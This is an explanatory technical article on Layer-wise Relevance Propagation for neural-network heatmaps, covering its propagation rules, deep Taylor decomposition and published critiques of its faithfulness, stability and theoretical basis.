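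### Different rules at different depths

Users rarely apply one rule throughout an image network. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top of the network. They recommend the ε-rule for the upper layers, where each neuron typically connects to all neurons below, and the γ-rule or the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers underneath, which scan the image for local patterns. Users then apply the pixel rule in the last step.

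The reasoning is that stacked convolutional layers form a very uneven function, which makes the effect of a single pixel hard to isolate. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over a group of pixels that act together. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows this pattern, using the ε-rule (ε = 1) for the final classification layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers.

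Samek and colleagues' review compares a single rule with a mixture of rules on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. With the ε-rule on all layers, the heatmap showed that the network relied on the person and not the background, but positive and negative spots alternated so often that little else was readable. A mixture of rules gave connected regions, which showed, for instance, that baldness counted as evidence for both the 0–2 and the 60-and-over age groups.

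The recommendations have many exceptions. The ε-rule alone worked well for a convolutional network that classified text. In tests on the image side of the question-answering network, using the z⁺-rule in every layer worked better than a mixture of rules. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the much deeper GoogleNet gave more stable results with α = 1 and β = 0. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, the chapter suggests first trying the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to set.

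Some of this advice is based on how the heatmaps look. In 2016, Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 because these values produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Montavon and colleagues suggest that users who are unhappy with their heatmaps try more rules and select one by a measure of quality. They acknowledge that the choice then depends entirely on that measure. A readable heatmap is useful, but it may be readable because the rule has removed something the network used, and only separate tests of faithfulness can detect that.

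### One modified backward pass

Standard software can apply the rules one layer at a time instead of one connection at a time. LRP-0, the ε-rule and the γ-rule all take the same four steps, which the small network can illustrate with γ = 1. Its inputs are (2, 1), and its hidden neurons have relevance (5.45, −0.45).

1. Run the layer forward with the altered weights and without the ReLU. This gives the denominators, z = (6, 3).
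2. Divide the relevance by them, s = (0.91, −0.15).
3. Send s backward through the altered weights, as in an ordinary gradient computation. This gives c = (1.52, 1.97).
4. Multiply by the inputs, which gives the relevance (3.03, 1.97).

This layer-by-layer loop is awkward to write for networks with branches and shortcuts, such as ResNet, so Samek and colleagues' review describes a second method, which changes the network's slopes but not its output. For example, h₂ has the value 1, and with γ = 1 its altered sum is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. The program multiplies this sum by 1/3 to get back to 1, and treats the 1/3 as a constant when computing slopes. The slopes are then 2/3 and −1/3 instead of 1 and −1. With this change in every layer, a single call to the ordinary gradient function returns the factors c for the whole network, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the heatmap.

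LRP therefore takes only a few times as much computation as one prediction. Montavon and colleagues estimate that LRP, including the forward pass, takes three times as much computation as a forward pass alone for the z⁺-rule, five times for the αβ-rule in general and seven times for the pixel rule. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured speeds on a graphics processor. On VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers and 138 million weights, LRP produced about 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients averaged over several starting points to reduce noise, and 2.4 for covering patches of the image. On ResNet-50 the figures were 189, 8.7 and 4.0, in the same order.

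LRP's speed depends on access to the inside of the network. It needs the weights and activations of every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer, so a new network design can require new rules before LRP can explain its predictions. Integrated gradients needs only the gradient, and covering patches works even on a commercial service that returns only its answers.

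## What does deep Taylor decomposition prove about the rules?

The first propagation rules gave plausible heatmaps, but many possible rules satisfied conservation, and Bach and colleagues had no strong theoretical reason for picking one over another. Later in 2015, Montavon, Bach and colleagues acknowledged in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice had been mainly heuristic, and they proposed a theory to justify it. The paper appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in 2017. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) treats each step of the backward pass as a small approximation problem, whose solution is a propagation rule.

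### Why one expansion is not enough

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function from its value and slope at a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + f′(x̃)(x − x̃)

For f(x) = x², the first-order Taylor estimate of f(3) from the reference point 2 is 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, where the second term is the slope at 2 times the distance from 2 to 3. The true value is 9, so the residual is 1. A function of many inputs has one slope term for each input. If the reference point is a root point, where the function is zero, the first term is zero and the slope terms divide the score, apart from the residual, among the inputs. Montavon and colleagues define these terms as the relevance of the inputs.

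For example, a good root point for a photograph of a building would be the same photograph with the building blurred so that the network no longer detects it. Only the building differs between the two images, so the trees and the sky receive no relevance.

Searching for the nearest root, an image with a score of zero, is slow when the network is large, and the search can fail because the problem may have many local solutions. The nearest root may also differ from the photograph only by an adversarial perturbation, a change too small to see that still alters the network's answer, and a heatmap of such changes is hard to interpret. The slopes of deep networks are also noisy, and any residual is relevance that no pixel receives.

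Montavon and colleagues tried expanding around an approximate nearest root on small networks that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. With one hidden layer of detectors, the expansion placed most of the relevance it assigned on the correct digit but lost a large part of the total. With two such layers, the heatmaps became noisy and incomplete.

DTD therefore expands one neuron at a time. The roots of a single ReLU neuron are easy to find because they are the points where its weighted sum is zero. Its slopes are its weights, and on the active side of the ReLU the expansion has no residual.

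### Deriving the z⁺-rule

The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions. To derive it, deep Taylor decomposition starts with a neuron k whose relevance Rₖ is known and expresses that relevance as a function of the activations aⱼ in the layer below.

1. Assume that the relevance is the neuron's activation times a positive factor cₖ, and that this factor stays constant when the activations below change. Then Rₖ = cₖ max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ), where bₖ is the bias.
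2. Choose a search direction. The activations below come from ReLUs, so the root point should have no negative coordinates either. Shrink every activation with a positive weight by the same fraction t, and leave the others alone. At t = 1, no positive contribution remains. If the bias is zero or negative, the sum is then zero or negative too, so the search must have reached a root on the way.
3. Find the root point. The sum starts at aₖ and falls by t Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺, so it reaches zero at t = aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺.
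4. Multiply each slope by the distance moved. The slope for aⱼ is cₖwⱼₖ, and the distance is taⱼ for positive weights and zero for the rest. This gives

Rⱼ←ₖ = cₖwⱼₖ⁺ · taⱼ = (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) Rₖ

which is the z⁺-rule. An inactive neuron has no relevance and passes nothing on. The short workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* states the conditions for using the rule as positive inputs and a negative bias.

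The messages that neuron j receives sum to aⱼ times a new non-negative factor. The derivation can therefore be repeated one layer down if this factor is also constant.

The factor isn't strictly constant, because it depends on the relevance of the neurons above and on the sums in the denominators, and both change with the activations below. Montavon and colleagues describe this dependence as weak and treat the factor as approximately constant. One part of it stays the same when all the activations of the neurons being pooled grow or shrink together, but they don't prove a limit on how much the rest can vary.

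The approximation can change the answer. In the small network of the previous section, inputs of 2 and 1 give h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 1 and an output of 2h₁ − h₂ = 5. The z⁺-rule assigns all 5 units of relevance to h₁, so the factor for h₁ is 5/3. Swapping the inputs leaves h₁ at 3 but lowers h₂ to zero, which raises the output to 6 and the factor to 2.

With the factor fixed at 5/3, the relevance of h₁ is 1.67(x₁ + x₂), so x₁ receives 3.33 and x₂ receives 1.67. Without the approximation, the relevance of h₁ is the full output, which equals x₁ + 3x₂ near this input. Expanding that function around the origin gives x₁ 2 and x₂ 3, the same as gradient × input, so the approximation reverses the ranking of the two inputs in this network.

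### Other root points, other rules

A different search direction gives a different rule. Pixels, for example, have a lowest and a highest possible value, so Montavon and colleagues search towards the image in which every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight has its highest. No permitted image gives the neuron a lower sum, so if the permitted range includes zero and the bias isn't positive, the search must meet a root. This gives the pixel rule, zᴮ. If the inputs can take any value, the search can go straight to the nearest root, which gives the w²-rule.

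The neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how much depends on this choice. Its value is 1 at the inputs (2, 1), and every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root.

| Search from (2, 1) | Root point | Shares of x₁, x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs together | (0, 0) | 2, −1 | LRP-0 |
| Shrink x₁ only | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | z⁺-rule |
| Towards (0, 2), if values run from 0 to 2 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.67, 0.33 | zᴮ-rule |
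| Straight to the nearest root | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | w²-rule |
| Raise x₂ only | (2, 2) | 0, 1 | no standard rule |

The root in the last row is as valid as the others. The neuron would have been inactive if x₂ had been 2, so relative to that root, x₂ should receive all the relevance because its value is low.

Any division of a neuron's value corresponds to some root point, as long as no weight is zero. If the desired shares r₁, r₂ and so on add up to the neuron's value, the point with coordinates xᵢ − rᵢ/wᵢ is a root that produces those shares.

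Requiring root points to have no negative coordinates narrows the choice more for some neurons than for others. For h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the origin is the only such root, so the shares must be 2 and 1, but for h₂ all five rows of the table remain possible.

### What follows and what is assumed

Montavon and colleagues prove that their rules produce heatmaps that conserve relevance and are positive, meaning no pixel receives a negative value. They call such heatmaps consistent. The proofs cover networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, where the biases are zero or negative and the output is the sum of the neurons' activations. The z⁺-rule also requires non-negative inputs, and the pixel rule requires inputs within the permitted range. In deeper networks, both properties carry over from layer to layer when every layer above the first uses the z⁺-rule.

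Having these properties does little to show that a heatmap is right. Montavon and colleagues describe two useless methods that are also consistent. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels of every image, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. They conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

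The proofs also don't test the derivation, because the form of the fraction in the z⁺-rule makes the shares non-negative and makes them add up to 1 whether or not the factor cₖ is constant.

Positivity is partly an assumption that the network contains no evidence against its decision. The small network breaks this assumption because h₂ lowers the output. Large pretrained networks usually break the condition on biases as well. For these, Montavon and colleagues let positive biases absorb relevance, so the pixels no longer receive the full score.

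They checked the constant factor indirectly. For the two-layer digit network, they trained a second model to predict the relevance of the hidden neurons from the activations below and information from the layer above. They then decomposed this model's predictions instead of assuming a constant factor. The heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the simple version. This is somewhat reassuring, but similar heatmaps on one small network are weak evidence for networks with dozens of layers.

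### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

The most detailed criticism of the theory came from another Berlin university, Freie Universität. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) asked why some rules produce heatmaps that largely ignore a network's later layers, and whether the theory allows this.

Sixt and Landgraf start from the regions in which a ReLU network is linear. Within one region, a first-order expansion is exact. If the root point lies in another region, the slopes there may be completely different, and the error is unbounded. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region from which root points may come. At every layer, the root point must stay within the linear region of the rest of the network. These regions can be tiny in deep networks, so DTD has the same difficulty that made a single expansion unattractive.

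They also find a flaw in the condition on biases, which Montavon and colleagues introduced to guarantee that the origin is a root. A neuron such as ReLU(x − 1) has zero value and zero slope at the origin, so an expansion around that point explains none of the neuron's output on inputs that activate it.

According to another proposition, if the root point stays fixed while the input moves within its region, relevance is the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, plus any relevance at the root point. When the root point is the origin and the relevance there is zero, this is gradient × input, whose instability was one of the reasons for developing DTD.

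If the root points depend on the input, the relevance formula contains an additional term for how quickly they change with it. DTD places almost no restriction on this rate of change. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is underconstrained, because a suitable choice of input-dependent root points could justify any explanation. They argue this from their formula but don't state it as a theorem.

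In the small network, the z⁺-rule's root point for the output neuron is h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1, since 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If this point stays fixed, the relevance of h₁ is 2(h₁ − 0.5), which rises equally fast with x₁ and x₂. If the root point is recomputed for each input, it is always at h₁ = h₂/2. The relevance of h₁ is then 2h₁ − h₂, which rises three times as fast with x₂ as with x₁. In both cases h₁ has a relevance of 5 at the actual input. But shrinking the two inputs together to find the next root point gives x₁ and x₂ relevances of 3.33 and 1.67 in the first case, and 2 and 3 in the second.

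The example also shows that the reduction to gradient × input for fixed root points is less general than it first appears. Here the fixed root gives the z⁺-rule's answer, and the moving one gives gradient × input. The proposition's formula uses a single root point for each layer, but DTD allows a separate one for every neuron in the layer above. With separate root points, even fixed ones need not lead back to the gradient. This strengthens the criticism that the theory does not determine the explanation.

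Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each further expansion would then introduce a higher-order derivative. A network with n layers would therefore involve derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how these behave in combination.

To test the root points used in practice, they built a three-layer network with ten neurons per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They calculated the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, though equal gradients don't guarantee that they are in the same region. Every rule they tested produced some root points that failed this check, and for one rule only 38.7 percent passed. Some root points gave exactly the same network output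 as the input, so the difference between the root point and the input could not explain that output.

The network was untrained, which is enough to refute a general claim but shows little about how often trained networks have the problem. The experiment is best read as a test of whether the factor is constant. If it were, only the neuron's own ReLU would matter, and the rules place their root points correctly for that ReLU. The failures show that the rest of the network changes on the way to the root point.

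No published reply from the Berlin group has been found, though one may exist. Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory and recommended methods with a simpler rationale, such as measuring which information can be deleted without changing the output. Others have kept the framework and looked for better ways to select root points. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) does this while accepting that roots can lie outside the locally linear region.

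### A way of designing rules

DTD is a way of designing rules and does not prove that their heatmaps are correct. A proof of correctness would need a set of requirements that only one method satisfies. For example, four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Sixt and Landgraf point out that DTD has no comparable result. This matters because supporters of LRP have cited the theory as a reason to trust the method. In a 2022 overview, Samek and his co-authors praised LRP for its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

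DTD has been useful for designing rules because it turns a vague choice between formulas into a question about which reference input, or root point, a neuron's actual input should be compared with. The pixel rule came from answering that question for inputs with fixed limits. Kindermans and colleagues criticized LRP but used the same framework to learn root points from data.

The derived rules did not beat the earlier ones in every respect. Montavon and colleagues compared the two sets on the digit networks and on two large image networks. The DTD heatmaps looked similar across all the networks without any adjustment, while the best settings for the older rules differed from case to case. But the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not yet explain this advantage and left the question to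 future work.

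## Do the heatmaps show what the network really uses?

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The Berlin group's own test, pixel-flipping, deletes the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. If the network relied on those parts, the score should fall quickly.

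### Deleting the most relevant pixels first

Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015 by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs the same year in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by relevance, and replaced them one by one with random colours, running the network again after each replacement. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image, and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the influence of chance.

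Their measure is the average fall in the score over all steps, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the last step, then for one image

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

where k runs from 0 to L. Suppose the score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 5 and 5 as three squares disappear. The falls from the starting score are 0, 4, 5 and 5, so the AOPC is 3.5. Replacing the same squares in a worse order might give scores of 10, 9 and 5 and an AOPC of only 1.5, even though the final image is equally damaged.

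Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which ranks pixels by the size of their slopes, with deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's filters backward, and with a random order. They used two ready-made networks and 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, followed by deconvolution, and LRP's ε-rule scored slightly higher than its αβ-rule. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order. The network used there had been trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its slopes were therefore unreliable on photographs from another collection.

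LRP's heatmaps also compressed to smaller JPEG files, which suggests they contain less noise. On SUN397 they averaged 14 kilobytes, compared with 20 for deconvolution and 25 for sensitivity analysis. But a small file is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap that gave every pixel the same score would compress best.

The AOPC results are evidence for explaining a prediction by each pixel's contribution to the score instead of by the score's slope. They are weaker evidence for LRP's particular rules, because neither competing method is designed to divide the score among the pixels. Gradient × input does divide it, and nearly coincides with the ε-rule when ε is small, but the comparison left it out.

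The test also has the same weakness as covering patches in grey, because the score may fall in reaction to the random colours themselves. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions this problem and a proposed remedy called ROAR, which retrains the network from scratch on images that already lack the pixels. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the new network can learn to use whatever remains. ROAR therefore measures whether the deleted pixels held information that was unavailable elsewhere in the image. It can miss pixels that the original network relied on if other pixels held the same information.

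A remedy that needs less computation is to replace each square with the same square from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) do this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* but acknowledge that the images are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different measurements. Every method in a comparison is tested with the same replacements, so the ranking is more informative than the individual scores. The ranking can still be distorted, because scattered deletions damage an image differently from a single large hole.

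### Rules that barely depend on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that heatmaps can ignore a network's last layers. Those layers decide between the classes, so a heatmap that ignores them can't explain why the network chose one class over another. With the z⁺-rule, their VGG-16 heatmaps of the same photograph were almost identical for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

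The arithmetic of the backward pass causes this. Each step down a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of shares, and under the z⁺-rule no share is negative. Suppose each layer has a left and a right neuron. The left neuron always sends 70 percent of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30 percent to the right one, while the right neuron always sends 40 percent to the left and 60 percent to the right. The table follows one unit of relevance from two starting points.

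| Layers passed | Starting at the left neuron | Starting at the right neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30 percent of its previous size, so after ten layers only about six millionths of the original difference remains. By then both columns are close to 0.571 and 0.429, and the result barely depends on where the relevance started.

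A matrix has rank one when all its columns point in the same direction. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches such a matrix. Their proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no lower neuron in common. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives new columns inside that cone, and repeated multiplication narrows it to a line. Once the cone has narrowed to a line, the upper layers can change the overall strength of a heatmap but not its pattern, and displaying heatmaps on a common scale removes the difference in strength too.

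Negative shares can prevent this. If, for each unit of relevance it holds, a neuron sends 2 units to the neuron directly below and −1 unit to the other, the total stays the same, but the difference between the two starting points triples at every layer. This preserves information about the class along with every small irregularity, which fits the noisy heatmaps that LRP-0 produces in deep networks.

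The theorem applies to the z⁺-rule and the other rules from deep Taylor decomposition. It doesn't cover the αβ-rule with negative relevance, so Sixt and colleagues tested that case experimentally. They inserted random relevance at an upper layer, passed it down, and measured how closely the results from different starts aligned. With the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, the results converged on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. They did not converge for LRP-0 or for DeepLIFT, a related method in which positive and negative relevance can influence each other. Methods that use ordinary gradients or only alter the input are also unaffected.

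These results count against the Berlin group's advice to try the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar network. They count less against the group's usual recommendation for image networks, which is to mix rules. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture with LRP-0 in the final, fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changes to the later layers mostly affected how much relevance each region of the image received and hardly altered the pattern within a region. Such a heatmap can show which animal in a photograph counts as evidence for "cat", but it may not show which details of that animal mattered.

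Mixing helped less on ResNet-50. That network averages over all locations just before its single fully connected layer, so every location starts the backward pass with the same gradient. Its last convolutions also work on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so a few steps are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, which helps explain why users hadn't noticed the defect. A heatmap that outlines the object looks right for the predicted class even if it would look the same for any other class. Sixt and colleagues also accept that the defect may be harmless in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

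### Heatmaps of randomized networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in 2018. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working down. If a heatmap stays the same while the network's answers become meaningless, it can't depend on the replaced weights. Sixt and colleagues applied this test to LRP on VGG-16 and compared the heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. With the rules that converge, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomized some convolutional layers.

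Binder and colleagues, including five of the six people who introduced LRP, replied that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. They started from a conflict between its results and those of another kind of test. On three image networks, several LRP variants and another method, guided backpropagation, did worse than gradient-based methods in the randomization test. Yet the same LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the most relevant squares of the images.

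Noise partly explains this. A program that printed fresh random dots for every network would do extremely well in the randomization test, because two unrelated patterns of dots have almost no similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that the expected SSIM between heatmaps is lowest when they are uncorrelated, given fixed average brightness and no negative correlation. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so a gradient heatmap can change completely without being especially sensitive to what the network learned.

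Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful heatmap should therefore show the grass as irrelevant before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized the layers above the twelfth in VGG-16, lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

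Strong activations have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the neuron's weights are random with an average of zero, a theorem in the reply implies at most about a 3 percent chance that the stronger group makes a positive contribution smaller than the weaker group's. The regions that were strongly active before randomization are therefore likely to dominate the heatmap afterwards.

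In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. They used LRP to separate the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the part that passed through the randomized weights. Only the part that passed through the weights changed much, and it was the smaller one.

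Binder and colleagues still agree that a heatmap should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the test only to check whether it changes, not to compare two methods that both pass. That is a convincing objection to ranking methods by SSIM, but it doesn't refute the rank-one result. The network was intact in the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, so skip connections and surviving activations can't explain why the heatmaps were similar. The form of the propagation rule also makes random relevance align as it passes down through the layers, regardless of what the test measures.

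Good results in deletion tests don't settle this question either. Guided backpropagation also did well in them, although its heatmaps depend very little on the network's last layers. When a photograph shows only one object, deleting that object lowers the score of the correct class, so a heatmap can pass the test without showing anything about how the network chooses between classes. Images with several objects would be a harder test.

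### Inputs that only cancel noise

A heatmap can also be faithful to the model and still mislead readers about the data. In Kindermans and colleagues' example, the input that held only the disturbance is a suppressor variable, which has no statistical relation to the quantity of interest but helps the model by cancelling noise in another input. Stefan Haufe and colleagues had described this problem for linear models in 2014.

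Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. LRP-0 assigns relevance 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂.

The relevances also change with the noise. If the noise is −2, the inputs are −1 and −2 and the output is still 1, but x₁ now has relevance −1 and x₂ has relevance 2. The answer seems to come entirely from x₂, which carries only noise, while x₁, which carries the signal, seems to count against it. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions, assigns all the relevance to x₁ in the first case and to x₂ in the second.

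Other explanation methods share this problem with LRP. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the formulas for many methods on a similar problem with two inputs. They call an input important only if it is statistically related to the target. By this standard, integrated gradients and widely used methods such as SHAP and LIME wrongly give the suppressor importance. The few methods that gave it none all used the statistics of the training data, including correlations between inputs.

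Pixel-flipping has the same property. Suppose the signal is 1 or −1 and the noise is 2 or −2, with all combinations equally likely. The full model makes no errors. Removing x₁ raises the average squared error to 5, and removing x₂ raises it to 4, so the test rates the suppressor almost as important as the input with the signal. Wilming and colleagues note that such a test is in effect an explanation method itself. Since the objection applies to both LRP and pixel-flipping, agreement between them doesn't refute it.

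PatternAttribution, Kindermans and colleagues' alternative to LRP, uses the training data to estimate how each input varies with the output. Here x₁ varies with the output and x₂ doesn't, so all the relevance goes to x₁. In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, the method takes the noise as its root point. At that point both inputs are 2 and the output is zero, and only x₁ has to change to reach the actual input. This works for a linear model, but Sixt and colleagues found that in a deep network, VGG-16, PatternAttribution's backward pass also converges towards rank one, though more slowly than the z⁺-rule's.

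One can still defend LRP on the grounds that the model does use x₂, since without it the output in the first case would be 3 instead of 1. LRP addresses the question of an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails, and who therefore needs to see x₂ in the explanation. Including x₂ would mislead a biologist asking which measurements carry information about a disease.

People may misread a heatmap of what the network uses as showing which features are themselves related to the class. Wilming and colleagues imagine a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a heatmap of a tissue image and ignores the rest, so the explanation reinforces a mistaken belief. They also point out that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one class. Both can be highlighted, but only the confounder predicts the class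 by itself, and finding out which is present requires looking at the data.

They call their standard of importance tentative, and their formulas cover only a linear problem in which the suppressor is completely unrelated to the target. If the suppressor also carried a little of the signal, they say, it would be unclear how much importance it should receive.

### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

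The next criticism came from inside the Berlin group. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can alter an image almost invisibly so that the heatmap shows whatever they want while the network gives the same answer. In one example, the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying the explanation had been manipulated. Müller was a co-author, and most of the team worked at TU Berlin.

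The procedure resembles training, but it changes the image instead of the network. Each step measures how far the heatmap is from the target and how far the network's output has moved from the original, then changes the pixels slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors. The slope of a ReLU is constant except at the bend, so it can't be used to work out how to change a gradient heatmap. The researchers therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function during the search, then checked the finished image on the original network.

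"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (2019) tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, altering 100 images for each method so that their heatmaps would match those of other photographs. For LRP, it used the z⁺-rule, with the pixel rule in the first layer. Every altered image kept its classification, and the network's output typically changed by about a thousandth. The new heatmaps closely resembled their targets, so a picture of a dog could have the heatmap of a cat. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

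The z⁺-rule looked stable in the small network that computes the larger of two numbers, but that kind of stability evidently offers little protection in a large network against someone searching for a weak spot.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the weakness by the shape of the network's function. All the images that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image points at a right angle to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the score. ReLUs create sharp bends. Replacing them with the softplus function,

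softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

rounds off the bends, and more so when β is small. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the αβ-rule.) For such networks, they prove that the change in the normalized gradient is at most β times a constant times the distance travelled along the surface.

Their remedy follows from this bound. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus functions and β of about 1 produces the explanation. Smoothing restored the original heatmaps for manipulated images with all the methods they tried, including LRP. It also made new attacks harder, even those designed against the smoothed version. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging over noisy copies of the image typically takes 10 to 50.

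The proof covers only gradients, so the evidence for LRP is experimental. Smoothing the network makes heatmaps more stable, but it may also make them less faithful to the original network, because the smoothed copy computes a different function. With β = 1, for example, a neuron whose sum is 0 has an activation of about 0.69 in the copy and 0 in the original.

The danger of this attack depends on who supplies the images. The manipulator needs a long targeted search and, in these experiments, full access to the network, so ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce the same effect. But if the company under audit chooses the images, the auditor can't treat a plausible heatmap as proof of how the model decides.

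### Do the impossibility theorems cover LRP?

Some critics argue that whole families of attribution methods are bound to fail at certain tasks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers the use of attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chance of approval. The main theorem concerns methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

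For such methods, the theorem shows that no procedure based only on an input's attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing about how the model responds to changes in that input. Suppose a function f of one input has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, with 0 as the baseline. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 at x = 1, whether f rises steadily from 0 to 1 or climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. The attribution therefore can't show whether f is rising or falling at x = 1.

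Conservation differs from completeness because LRP divides the score itself rather than its difference from a baseline's score, and because biases can absorb part of the score. The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the bias and nothing to x. A complete method with a baseline of 0 must assign 1 to x.

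The theorem cannot hold for LRP-0. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives gradient × input, so dividing an input's relevance by the input's value recovers the gradient, unless the value is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. LRP-0 conserves the whole score in networks without biases, but those networks can't form the bends that the proof needs.

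The z⁺-rule falls outside the theorem for another reason. In the theorem, an attribution depends only on the function a model computes, the example and the baseline, but the z⁺-rule also depends on how the network computes that function. The small network from the earlier sections has the output 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For nonnegative inputs, a network with the output ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives the same answer. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 5, but the z⁺-rule assigns 3.33 to x₁ and 1.67 to x₂ in the first network, and 2 and 3 in the second.

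Whether this is a flaw again depends on what one wants to know. Someone asking how a network arrives at its output may expect different computations to have different explanations, but the difference does not help someone asking how the output would respond to a change in the inputs, since the two networks respond identically.

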